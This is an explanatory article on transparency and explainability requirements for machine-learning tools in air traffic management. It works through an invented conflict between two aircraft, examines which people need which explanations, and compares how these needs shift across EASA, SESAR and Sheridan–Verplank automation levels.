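# Transparency requirements for machine learning in safety-critical automation: what must be explained, to whom, and at which level of automation

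## What is a transparency requirement, and why do learned systems need one?

A transparency requirement obliges whoever builds or runs an automated system to let certain people find out what the system does, why, and within what limits it works. Such requirements matter most in safety-critical automation, where a wrong output can kill people, and machine learning has made them harder to meet. A conventional program contains rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings come from training on data. Nobody chose those settings one by one, so nobody can explain them by recalling the reasons for each choice.

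### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Much of the work on transparency requirements comes from aviation, and air traffic control is a convenient example. Two cruising aircraft are in conflict when they will come within 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) of each other horizontally and simultaneously within 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers try to spot such pairs early and choose an instruction to keep them apart, a job they call "conflict detection and resolution". Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists it among the concrete uses of machine learning in aviation.

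*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a prototype that does this job for en-route traffic in Spain. They built it in TAPAS, a European research project on air traffic management (ATM). Every 30 seconds the tool receives new radar tracks and flight plans, projects each aircraft's path 10 minutes ahead and looks for pairs that will come closer than the minimum separation. It then proposes an instruction: change height by one level, turn by 10 or 20 degrees, change speed by 7 knots, or fly direct to a later point on the flight plan.

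In an invented example, one aircraft flies east and another north, at the same height and at 480 knots each, or 8 miles a minute. The eastbound aircraft is 64 miles short of the point where their tracks cross, and the northbound aircraft is 60 miles short. The tool warns that they will pass 2.8 miles apart in 7 minutes and 45 seconds, and proposes that the northbound aircraft turn right by 10 degrees.

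The warning comes from a geometric calculation using the northbound aircraft's position **r** and velocity **v**, both relative to the eastbound aircraft. If both aircraft hold their course and speed, they are closest at time t* = −(**r**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**), and the distance between them is then |**r** + **v**t*|. Here **r** is (64, −60) miles and **v** is (−8, 8) miles a minute, so t* is 992/128, or 7.75 minutes, and that distance is the length of (2, 2), about 2.8 miles.

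The proposed turn, by contrast, comes from a neural network in the TAPAS prototype. The team trained it on a year of Spanish traffic data using reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. A simple calculation confirms that the turn works if the pilot starts it at once. It widens the gap to about 10.5 miles, while the same turn to the left would leave 4.8 miles, which is still too close. But the calculation doesn't explain why the network proposed turning this aircraft instead of moving the other one, or show whether its proposals will be as good in different traffic.

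### Where the trail from requirement to code ends

The warning half of the tool shows how engineers traditionally gain confidence in software. They begin with a "shall" statement, in this case that the tool shall warn of every pair that will lose separation within 10 minutes. They break it into smaller ones (compute the time of closest approach, compute the distance, compare it with 5 miles and 1,000 feet), and a programmer turns each of these into a few lines of code. A reviewer can then trace the line containing the 5 back to the requirement it serves, or start from the requirement and find the line and the test that exercises it. Engineers call this two-way link traceability. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, points out that current aviation standards all assume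 that someone has specified the behaviour explicitly and that others can trace it and verify it with deterministic tests.

An engineer can still write the top-level requirement for the network that proposes the turn: the tool shall propose an instruction that restores separation. But the network produces its output using a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, and the engineer cannot point to a weight that implements the 5-mile limit. The slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard from two industry bodies, contrast design "by humans for humans", in which source code traces to functional requirements, with a low-level design developed by a machine, which people cannot directly understand or trace to what the function needs. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, says more cautiously in a paper for Asian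 and Pacific aviation authorities that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully" by passing requirements down from level to level.

Testing is also less informative for learned systems. With ordinary code, testers measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. A branch that no test reaches points to a missing test or to code that nobody asked for. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can score 100 per cent. Coverage therefore no longer shows whether the testing was thorough.

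The machine learning models that aviation authorities are now considering stop learning before they enter service. Given the same tracks twice, such a network will propose the same turn twice, unless someone has built randomness into the software around it. People in the field do sometimes describe learned systems as unpredictable. The page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee behind the draft standard, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. For these models, that seems wrong, or at least misleading. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but that the logic behind them consists of correlations from data and not of requirements written by people, so there is no written reason for the behaviour.

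Conventional development produces a good deal of transparency as a by-product of writing requirements and readable code. This mostly benefits developers and certifiers, while operators have long worked with conventional programs that are black boxes to them. Learned systems lack this by-product, so they need a transparency requirement that states explicitly what information must be provided and to whom.

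EASA's concept paper of March 2024, the fullest guidance so far from an aviation regulator, addresses the gap in two ways. First, it adds "learning assurance" to "development assurance", the planned work of showing that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Learning assurance does the same for errors in the learning process, and must show that the learned component performs as required, handles new data and stays robust. Second, the paper includes explainability, which EASA calls a key property for any safety-related AI system. EASA concedes that applicants may not always be able to open the black box far enough, and expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

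### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, explanation

These words overlap in ordinary English, and specialists do not use them consistently either.

Interpretability is a property of a model, the degree to which a person can follow from the model itself how an input leads to an output. A decision tree of a dozen yes-or-no questions is easily interpretable, and Valle and colleagues used a tree in another of their prototypes because they consider the method inherently interpretable. The network behind the proposed turn is not interpretable in this sense.

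Explainability is a property of the whole system, including the displays, logs and helper programs around the model. EASA defines it as the capability to provide people with "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a machine-learning application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation is one piece of that information, such as a line on a controller's screen about a particular turn. A system can therefore be explainable even if its model is not interpretable, as long as another part of the system supplies the information and the information is reliable, which is the harder condition to meet.

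The sources disagree about what "transparency" means. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for the European Commission, uses the term broadly, to cover the data, the system and even the business model. Explanations suited to the person receiving them are one part of it, along with traceability and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and what that system can and cannot do.

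Valle and colleagues turn this round. For them explainability offers insight into a model's inner mechanisms, and transparency is a further step: the ability to present explanations effectively, through pictures, text or examples, so that people with different expertise can use them. (They are not quite consistent. A few lines earlier they describe explainability as the thing that goes a step beyond transparency.)

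Whether a tool counts as transparent depends on the definition. The TAPAS conflict prototype has no component that explains how the network reached its decision. Its designers chose to show the situation the tool predicts: the aircraft involved, their heights, the separation they will lose, the time of closest approach and a severity score. This display meets the designers' definition of transparency but only a small part of the expert group's, because it leaves out the training data and the tool's limits.

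The wide sense of transparency suits safety work better, because several of the people who must judge a system need information that no explanation of an output contains. In this sense, transparency is how far the people concerned can find out what a system does, why, and within what limits, and explainability is one part of it. EASA now takes a similar approach, grouping the two terms together as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs.

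### One output or the whole model

A local explanation concerns a single output. For the two aircraft, it might be that the tool chose a right turn because a left turn would leave only 4.8 miles between them. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, for example that the tool favours turns over changes of height when traffic is light, and that it was trained only on en-route flights.

Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. Explaining a hundred individual conflicts gives a certifier little information about how the system will handle the next one, and a correct general description may not settle whether a particular turn is a good idea at that moment. The sentence about 4.8 miles in the local example is true of the traffic, but the network may have selected the right turn for a different reason.

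The kind of transparency a person needs depends on what they have to decide. Four people would ask different questions about the same warning and the same proposed turn.

| Who asks | When | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | In the minutes before the aircraft meet | Is the conflict real, and how long do I have? Why this aircraft, and why to the right? Will the turn bring it close to a third one? |
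| Trainer | Before controllers use the tool, and at refresher courses | In what traffic does it do well or badly? What does a bad proposal look like on the screen? What should a trainee check before accepting one? |
| Certifier | Before approval, and after changes | In what conditions has the developer shown that it works? How often does it miss a conflict, or propose a turn that leaves less than 5 miles? What is the evidence for traffic outside the training data? |
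| Investigator | After an accident or near miss | What data had the tool received at that update? What did it display, and when? Which version was running, and does it give the same output again? |

The controller and the investigator ask mainly about one output, whereas the trainer and the certifier ask mainly about the model as a whole. The controller has less than eight minutes and other aircraft to watch, while an investigator may have months and will want far more detail.

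EASA lists four groups whose needs drive explainability: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who later analyse what it did. Trainers are not on the list, and where the concept paper mentions what they teach, it mostly relies on existing licensing and training rules to pass the information on. This looks like a gap, because Valle and colleagues name training and certification as the phases in which the lack of explainability most limits the acceptance of such tools.

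### Principle, requirement, means of compliance

The expert group called its seven headings "key requirements", but in an engineer's sense they are principles, because they state aims. For example, the group wanted explanations of a system and its decisions to suit whoever receives them. Nobody could fail a system for not meeting that aim, because it doesn't specify who the recipient is, what the explanation must contain or when it must arrive.

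A requirement is a condition that a system either meets or does not. For the conflict tool, one requirement might be that whenever the tool proposes an instruction, the radar display shall show within one second which two aircraft are in conflict, their predicted minimum distance, and the time remaining. Two inspectors who disagree about the value of explanations could still agree on whether the tool meets this requirement.

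A means of compliance is a method, accepted by the authority, for showing that the system meets the requirement. Here it might be a simulator run with 500 recorded conflicts, in which software logs the display times and controllers say what they have understood. Another developer could propose a different method for the same requirement.

Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and chose it as a trial because it only gives advice and an error would do little harm. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test results and descriptions of the network, the conditions it was meant for, and its training data and process. They then agreed in writing how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

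An applicant cannot show that it meets a requirement if there is no accepted means of compliance. EASA wrote in 2024 that no such means was yet available for some of its more demanding objectives at the highest levels of criticality, so for the time being it would not accept any learned components at those levels.

### Where the requirements came from

Ethics guidelines led fairly directly to engineering objectives. The expert group published its guidelines in April 2019 and, after a trial period, turned them into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. EASA, which had made explainability a building block of its first AI roadmap in 2020, later went through the checklist and linked each question to its own objectives where it had any. For the question of whether users know that a piece of advice comes from an algorithm, for example, the agency points to training and to its objectives for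 what operators must be able to see.

The TAPAS research project aimed to derive general principles of transparency from experiments in air traffic management, according to its official description, CORDIS's *Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System*.

Since then the work has moved towards formal rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a third issue of its concept paper for comment, which extends to operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The industry standard for learned components is still a draft, and EUROCAE lists a target date of 31 December 2026. As SAE International and EUROCAE presented it in 2025, the standard's first issue excludes human factors, so it omits most of what the controller in the example would want to know.

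## Who needs an explanation, and for which decision?

The controller has to issue the right turn or think of something better, while the certifier has to decide whether controllers may use the tool at all. This difference suggests that a person needs an explanation when what they learn about the system could change a decision they have to make. Similarly, in decision theory, a fact that would not change someone's choice has no value for that choice.

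The explanation also has to arrive in time. If the northbound aircraft turns at once, it will pass about 10.5 miles from the other one, but each minute of delay reduces that distance by about a mile. After a little more than five and a half minutes, the same turn would leave less than the required 5 miles.

The test excludes explanations that only reassure. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, doubt that real-time explanations would help drivers of automated cars much, and see a stronger case for methods that help people analyse incidents afterwards. The test allows explanations for a trainee who studies the tool for a week without deciding anything, because the trainee's decisions come later.

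### EASA's four groups and two lists of motives

EASA's 2024 concept paper distinguishes four groups: developers, approvers, operators, and those who analyse what a system did, including maintenance staff and safety investigators. In a table of motives, it then combines them into two groups, operators and everyone else.

EASA lists operators' needs separately from everyone else's because operators want explanations that suit the operation, whereas the others want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings. Operators need explanations that help them trust the system, anticipate what it will do, and understand its actions and decisions. Everyone else needs explanations to make the system trustworthy, establish how inputs cause outputs, find the model's limits, expose bias in the data or the model, and identify and explain errors. They also need them to support certification and oversight,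 continuous analysis of the system's behaviour, and accident investigations.

The split is practical, since it separates information that must arrive within seconds from information that can wait. It fits the operators' decisions less well. Trust is not a decision, and a controller ought to trust the tool less when its proposal is bad. Spotting errors appears only on the other list, although rejecting a bad proposal is probably the most important thing a controller does with the tool. Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust*, surveyed 34 air traffic experts, who wanted to know why a tool performs well or badly and when it is likely to perform badly. (The survey pooled controllers with consultants, airport specialists and software developers, so it doesn't show what controllers alone would say.)

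EASA has also had trouble classifying maintainers. The concept paper groups them with investigators in one passage and with developers in another, while an earlier list in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* groups them with crews and controllers. The difficulty is understandable, because a technician who must decide whether to switch off a tool that keeps proposing odd turns has the same kinds of questions as an engineer but almost as little time as an operator to get answers.

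### Before, during or after

McDermid and colleagues divide people more finely, into eight classes: people whom an output affects although they don't use the system, end users, expert users, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. Their "end users" are people such as car drivers, who both use a system and bear its consequences. A controller would be an expert user. They also give six purposes for which these classes want explanations: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. Most of these purposes lead directly to a decision, such as whether to act on an output, consent to it or contest it.

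The table of examples from McDermid and colleagues also records when the explanation must arrive and whether it should be global or local. A regulator approving a system needs global explanations of the data and the model before anyone uses it, but doesn't need explanations of single outputs. An investigator needs both kinds after the event. EASA's table puts the regulator and the investigator in the same group, with the same motives. EASA also expects explanations of the whole model to go mainly to developers, certifiers and investigators, while McDermid and colleagues would give expert users a global explanation as well as a local one. They seem right on this point, because a controller who doesn't know where the tool is weak can't tell which proposals to check more closely.

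The table is illustrative. It rests on the authors' experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to check it. Their worked example for the regulator comes from intensive care. They trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. They then scored how strongly each input influenced the results. The slightly more accurate network gave more weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breathing.

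A regulator could hardly choose between the two models on accuracy. The scores don't settle the choice either, since a model that ignores gender can still be biased, but they give the regulator something to ask about. The charts took one to two minutes to compute on a modest computer. That delay wouldn't matter to a certifier, but a vehicle would travel a mile or two before its controller got the chart.

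### Patients appear, passengers mostly don't

Schemes from medicine, finance and law usually include the people a system affects. McDermid and colleagues write that these people should always be the core focus of ethics and safety. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, includes affected individuals and the organisations that represent them. For road vehicles, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) covers passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.

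None of EASA's four groups covers people who are merely passengers. Passengers do come into EASA's work as members of the public. According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), the agency is preparing a survey on how far people accept recommendations or decisions from AI, and whether operators must always be able to intervene. EASA therefore plans to ask passengers for their opinions, but does not treat them as people who are owed an explanation.

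The omission is easier to defend in aviation than it would be in a hospital, because a patient can refuse treatment based on a diagnostic system's output, while passengers have no say in whether their aircraft turns in response to the conflict tool's output. After a near miss, passengers may still have to decide whether to complain or seek compensation. A public investigation report can give them most of the information they need, provided the investigator could obtain it.

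The northbound pilot is the affected person with an urgent decision, but never sees the tool. The pilot hears an instruction over the radio and can refuse it if the turn leads into a thunderstorm. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) describe a similar problem in medicine. Their scheme includes a role for whoever makes the decision that the system informs, and they disagreed about whether that was the doctor, who chooses the options and is responsible for them, or the patient, who makes the final choice. The pilot probably doesn't need an explanation of the network. It is enough for the controller to say "traffic crossing from your left."

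### Seven actors and one right turn

The table applies the decision test to the two aircraft. The times are rough estimates, except for the controller's, which comes from the geometry.

| Actor | Decision | Question | Time available | Expertise assumed | Global or local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (controller) | Issue the turn, or do something else | Will it keep these two apart without creating a new conflict? | About 5 minutes until the turn stops working, with seconds for reading | Air traffic control | Local, with global knowledge from training |
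| Trainer | What to teach, and when a trainee is ready | Which kinds of traffic produce poor proposals, and how can a trainee recognise one? | Days or weeks | Air traffic control and teaching | Global, with local examples |
| Developer | Release the model, or change it | What made the network prefer this turn, and does the same cause produce bad turns elsewhere? | Weeks or months | Machine learning, some air traffic control | Both |
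| Certifier | Approve, restrict or refuse | Do its proposals restore separation across all the traffic it will handle? | Months | Safety engineering, enough machine learning to judge evidence | Mainly global |
| Maintainer | Leave the tool on, switch it off or call the developer | Does an odd proposal come from a faulty radar feed, a wrong version or the model? | Minutes or hours | Technical systems, not model design | Local, compared with a global description of normal behaviour |
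| Investigator | What caused the event, and what to recommend | What did the tool receive and propose, and did that influence the controller? | Months | Accident investigation, with specialists to call on | Local first, then global |
| Affected person (passenger) | Complain, seek compensation or let it rest | Did the tool play a part, and who is responsible? | Weeks or months afterwards | None | Local, in plain words |

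### One person in two roles

Many controllers also train their colleagues, and a controller who reports a strange proposal after a shift is starting to do an investigator's work. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people adopt the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles they don't hold.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) objects more generally to role-based schemes, arguing that they confuse what people know with what they need. Model builders get detailed debugging tools because they are experts, but an auditor might want the same detail without having the same expertise. The schemes also treat roles as fixed, although someone who stays in one job will need different things as the system becomes familiar. The paper proposes describing knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge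 can be formal, practical or personal, and can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the wider setting. For example, an air traffic controller may know nothing about neural networks but have twenty years of personal knowledge about how traffic behaves in one sector of airspace.

The criticism is fair, and it applies to the table above if the rows stand for job titles. The rows work better as decisions, because a controller who also trains others needs the operator's display during the shift and the trainer's material before a course, and doesn't have to be assigned a single role. Expertise has its own column because two certifiers making the same decision may need the same evidence at different levels of technical detail.

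### Useful to one, misleading to another

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues that an explanation made for one role is useless to people in another. It may also do harm. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) summarises studies of people working with AI, which indicate that an explanation that doesn't fit its reader can lead to misplaced reliance even when it is technically correct.

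The sentence saying that a left turn would leave only 4.8 miles helps the controller, whose decision depends on the traffic. A developer who mistook it for the network's reason might spend weeks looking in the wrong place. A chart of the inputs that most influenced the output could help a developer find a fault, but a busy controller might take it as a sign that somebody has checked the proposal.

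A nuclear example has the same problem with time. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design for a robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste. An operator who asks why the robot went to one waypoint instead of another learns that its sensors detected an obstacle. When a safety inspector asks why it can't go to a waypoint beside a waste drum, the software tests the instruction without moving the robot and reports the rule that blocks it. An inspector who saw only sensible explanations of past moves could wrongly conclude that the robot would never break the rule. The design, which had not yet been built, can answer the inspector because a logic-based planner makes the high-level decisions, whereas the network that proposes the turn has no such rule to report.

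If each actor receives a separate explanation, the explanations may contradict one another. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends linking every audience's version to one shared, versioned body of evidence and keeping the assumptions and disagreements visible. For the conflict tool, the controller's one-line message and the investigator's full log would then come from the same record. This makes the accounts consistent, but if the record is wrong about why the network acted, every version will repeat the mistake.

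### Trade secrets and attackers

Tomsett and colleagues expect a system's owners to decide how much each role may see, and suggest that owners might restrict information about its internals to protect intellectual property. Owners would then control access to information they have an interest in withholding, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the minimum disclosure. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, saw a similar conflict between a bank and its client, and some feared that an explanation could even increase the bank's advantage over the client.

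Trade secrets are a limited obstacle to explaining the conflict tool. The controller has no use for the network's weights, and the trainer can teach the tool's weaknesses without knowing its design. The certifier and the investigator may need the internals, but they can examine them in confidence. EASA advises authorities to ask early what documentation, test evidence and audit access they need, and what they can review directly or must leave to an independent assessor. A company can reasonably keep its training method from competitors, but it has a much weaker case for withholding the tool's known limits from the people who use it.

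Security is harder, because information that improves safety can also help an attacker. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) notes that the possible audiences for an explanation of a security system include the attacker. A trainer would want a list of traffic patterns in which the conflict tool fails, but so would someone able to feed false positions into the radar picture. Withholding the list from controllers would leave them unprepared for failures that occur without an attack. A more sensible division is to teach controllers what each failure looks like and how to respond, and to share the precise inputs that trigger it only with the developer, the certifier and, after an accident, the investigator.

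## How do the needs change as the machine takes over more decisions?

In the examples so far, the controller reads the proposed turn and gives the instruction by radio. If the tool sent the instruction itself, the controller would have to decide whether to stop it, and would need different information to do so. Engineers describe such changes with several scales of automation, which number their levels differently.

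### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who published it in 1978. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists the ten levels. In simpler words they are:

1. The human decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
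3. It offers only a short list.
4. It recommends one option.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the human vetoes it in time.
7. It acts by itself and always reports what it did.
8. It acts by itself and reports only on request.
9. It acts by itself and reports only when its own program calls for it.
10. It acts by itself and takes no account of the human.

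Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the human finds out about the computer's work, which decreases at each step. A designer who followed this scale upwards would make a system less transparent as it became more automated.

The scale is also incomplete because it deals almost entirely with choosing and acting. A tool that only warned of conflicts would sit at or near level 1, even though a controller can't resolve a conflict without knowing about it. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. Each can have its own level, from low to high. The TAPAS prototype is highly automated in the first two functions, recommends a decision in the third, and leaves the fourth to the controller.

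The division helps show what an explanation should cover. If the tool has an out-of-date flight plan for the northbound aircraft, the error is in the information, and even a good explanation of why the network recommends a right turn won't reveal it.

### Two European scales that don't line up

SESAR JU, Europe's air traffic management research partnership, uses five levels of automation in the 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan. EASA built its own scale on the four functions and added authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. A "directed" system leaves the operator full authority, and a "supervised" one leaves partial authority. With a "safeguarded" system, the operator can step in only when an alert shows that safety requires it. A "non-supervised" system has no operator.

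| SESAR level | EASA level, if the system uses AI | What the machine does | What the human does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Processes information in the background | Takes all decisions, without direct contact with the system | Full |
| 0, low automation | 1A | Gathers and analyses information for the operator | Takes all decisions | Full |
| 1, decision support | 1B | Offers options | Chooses and acts | Full |
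| 2, resolution support | 2A | Proposes the best solution and carries it out | Validates it first, or substitutes another | Full |
| 3, conditional automation | 2B | Chooses a solution and carries it out | Supervises and overrides | Partial |
| 4, confined automation | 3A | Decides and acts within set limits | Supervises when the machine asks | Limited |
| None | 3B | Decides and acts | Takes no part | None |

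The same level number can mean different degrees of autonomy on different scales. At level 3, the machine offers a short list of options in Sheridan and Verplank's scale, performs supervised automatic control in SESAR JU's, and has full authority in EASA's. Level 0 also differs, since EASA's 2024 concept paper had no such level and SESAR JU matched its level 0 to EASA's 1A. The level 0 that EASA described to Asian and Pacific authorities in 2026 covers systems with no direct contact with the operator and no link to decisions.

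The two scales also measure different things. An EASA level is fixed and reflects the most the system can do, whereas a SESAR level can change during a shift. For example, a system at SESAR level 4 drops to level 3 whenever a human intervenes. A tool with EASA level 3A may therefore work as a 2B tool for part of the day, so the controller needs a display that suits both.

### The right turn, from level 0 to level 2B

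The same conflict looks like this on EASA's scale. The versions of the tool are invented.

| EASA level | The tool's job | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sorts recorded tracks for traffic statistics | Controller | Controller | Nothing to override |
| 1A | Warns that the two aircraft will pass 2.8 miles apart | Controller | Controller | Controller can ignore it |
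| 1B | Lists three instructions that would separate them | Controller | Controller | Controller can ignore it |
| 2A | Proposes the right turn and sends it to the cockpit once the controller accepts | Controller | Tool | Controller, every time |
| 2B | Turns the northbound aircraft while the controller handles other flights | Tool, under supervision | Tool | Controller, every time |
| 3A | Resolves all conflicts in the sector within set limits | Tool | Tool | Controller, after an alert |
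| 3B | Resolves all conflicts with no controller on duty | Tool | Tool | Nobody in the operation |

At level 1 the controller has to understand the output. For a warning, this means knowing which aircraft are involved, how close they will come and how certain the prediction is. (The prototype's geometric warning contains no learned model and would have no EASA level on its own, so the 1A row assumes that a learned one has replaced it.) This explanation helps with false alarms, because a controller who looks at the pair can see that they will pass safely. Missed conflicts produce no warning to explain, so the controller has to know in advance which traffic the tool handles badly.

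A list of options brings a different risk, which is that the best option may be missing. EASA still counts a tool as 1B if it presents only a subset of the possible solutions. The controller should therefore know that the list may be incomplete, and should also see the predicted separation for each instruction on it.

At level 2A, the controller has to know when to accept the tool's suggestion and when to overrule it. The figure of 10.5 miles isn't enough, because the turn may restore separation and still send the aircraft into a thunderstorm. The controller mostly needs a list of the factors the tool leaves out. A controller who knows that it leaves out weather can check the weather and rely on the tool for the geometry.

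How the controller accepts a change also matters. The EUROCONTROL paper describes the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype whose neural network orders arriving and departing aircraft for a single runway. If one aircraft flies faster than expected, the assistant revises the order and can explain why on request, for example that the gap for a take-off has become too small. If the tower controller does nothing for a short time, the assistant applies the revision. The paper classes this as 2A.

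EASA's definition of 2A also covers a tool that waits for approval, whereas Sheridan and Verplank put approval at level 5 and veto at level 6. Their distinction is worth keeping for transparency because a controller confused by a proposal delays the turn under the approval rule but lets it go ahead under the veto rule. With a veto, the controller has to read the explanation within the time allowed for objecting, and having to request it uses up some of that time.

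EASA's boundary between levels 1 and 2A is also unclear. The 2024 paper puts automatic execution of a user's decision at 2A in one place, but elsewhere it allows automatic execution at level 1 and calls it irrelevant to the classification. An applicant in doubt must assume the higher level, which is sensible if that level also brings a better display.

At level 2B the controller no longer approves each turn beforehand, and has to notice a bad turn among several that the tool is handling. This requires knowing which flights the tool has taken on and what it is about to do with them. EASA wants human and machine to share "situation awareness" at this level, but concedes that a machine has only a representation of the situation. The controller needs to see enough of that representation to spot where it is wrong. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* expects supervisors to overrule the machine when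 they understand something about the operation that it has no information about, which they can do only if they know what information it has.

People disagree about where the important threshold lies. The EUROCONTROL paper places it between 2A and 2B, because no AI system in civil aviation today takes the initiative and negotiates tasks with a pilot. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, places it between level 2 and level 3, where responsibility shifts. The first answer seems better for an operator's understanding, because an operator who doesn't understand a proposal can refuse it up to 2A, but from 2B onwards the tool may already have acted.

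### At 3A, the alert has to come early

A 3A tool works silently while it stays within its limits. The controller can't usefully follow every turn and has no general right to intervene, so explaining each turn wouldn't help the controller make any decision. The controller needs to know when the system is moving outside its limits, early enough to take over.

With the two aircraft, this can leave the controller little time. The 10-degree turn works if ordered within about 5.5 minutes of the first warning and, by the same geometry, a 20-degree turn within about 6.6. If the tool stops after five minutes, the controller has about 30 seconds to order the gentler turn and a little over 90 seconds to order the sharper one. The EUROCONTROL paper reports that a sudden, unexpected event can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. If controllers react at all similarly, they would lose most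 of the 30 seconds before reading anything.

A requirement for 3A should therefore set a minimum time between the alert and the last moment when a simple instruction still works. The wording of the alert matters less, and "unable to resolve, two aircraft, four minutes" would probably be enough.

To raise such an alert, the system needs a definition of the conditions its learned component was designed for, which EASA calls the component's "operational design domain". Software can compare each input with those conditions and call the controller if, say, an aircraft of an unfamiliar type enters the sector. But this check raises no alert if the network proposes a bad turn in ordinary traffic. The controller might have caught that error at 2A, but 3A would need a separate safeguard, such as a conventional program that calculates the separation each proposed turn would leave and blocks the turn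 if the result is less than 5 miles. EASA lists output monitoring with a traditional backup among the ways to contain the remaining risk.

### Bainbridge's argument about taking over

Even an early alert helps only if the controller can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether operators can. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. But operators learn how a process behaves mainly by running it. Once they only monitor it, they get less practice, and when they have to take over, they know less about what has just been happening. The EUROCONTROL paper summarises her as saying that operators of more automated systems need more training for the rare cases in which they must intervene.

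The loss begins well below 3A. The same paper describes COMBI, a prototype that helps airline crews find another airport when bad weather has ruled out both the destination and the alternate. The search can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes, while COMBI offers up to three airports in under a minute. Crews who do the search themselves know why they rejected the nearest runway. They can recover some of that knowledge when using COMBI by querying its selection, but only for the questions they think to ask.

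Under SESAR JU's plans, controllers would concentrate on tasks too complex for the automation, which would put them in the position Bainbridge described, taking over in the hardest cases after handling few of the easy ones. They would also cover wider areas, and their qualifications would depend on operating the system rather than knowing a particular sector. This would weaken the local knowledge that lets an experienced controller see at once that a proposal is odd.

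A handover display can supply part of what is missing. It should show which instructions are already in force, which pair of aircraft is most urgent, how much time remains and why the tool has stopped. Most of this is information about the traffic, which a controller who had been working the sector would already have, and little of it concerns the network's reasoning. Lost skill has to be addressed through training, because no display can restore it in a minute.

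Bainbridge's argument is weaker for a system that doesn't depend on a human taking over. If a conventional program can always give a simple, safe instruction when the network reaches its limits, safety no longer depends on the controller understanding the situation quickly. The certifier then has to judge whether the backup works in all those cases.

### Level 3 in EASA's latest guidance

The proposed Issue 03 of 3 June 2026 extends EASA's guidance beyond level 2B, where it previously stopped. EASA writes that at level 3 the human user may be "remotely present" as well as absent. The new issue also covers reinforcement learning, which the 2024 issue excluded, so the earlier guidance did not cover a network like the one in the TAPAS prototype, even when the network only gave advice. Issue 03 is not law, and the rules that EASA is drafting cover only systems that assist people or cooperate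 with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight in Issue 03. Under remote oversight, a person elsewhere intervenes only after an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates the person who would otherwise be watching. EASA intends both to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

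When oversight is delegated to another system, that system needs measurements and thresholds, such as the predicted separation after each turn, rather than an explanation in EASA's sense, which is information for a human. The certifier now has two systems to assess and must understand whether the thresholds are right. The certifier must also find out whether both systems could fail together. For example, if the tool and its overseer use the same radar feed, a false position could cause errors in both.

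After a near miss at 2A, an investigator can ask the controller what was on the screen and why the turn looked acceptable. At 3B there is no controller to ask, so the recorded data must show what the tool received, what it did, and what the oversight system checked. Any staff elsewhere who keep the service running need to know when the oversight system has stopped the tool and whether they can safely restart it, but they don't need a reason for each turn.

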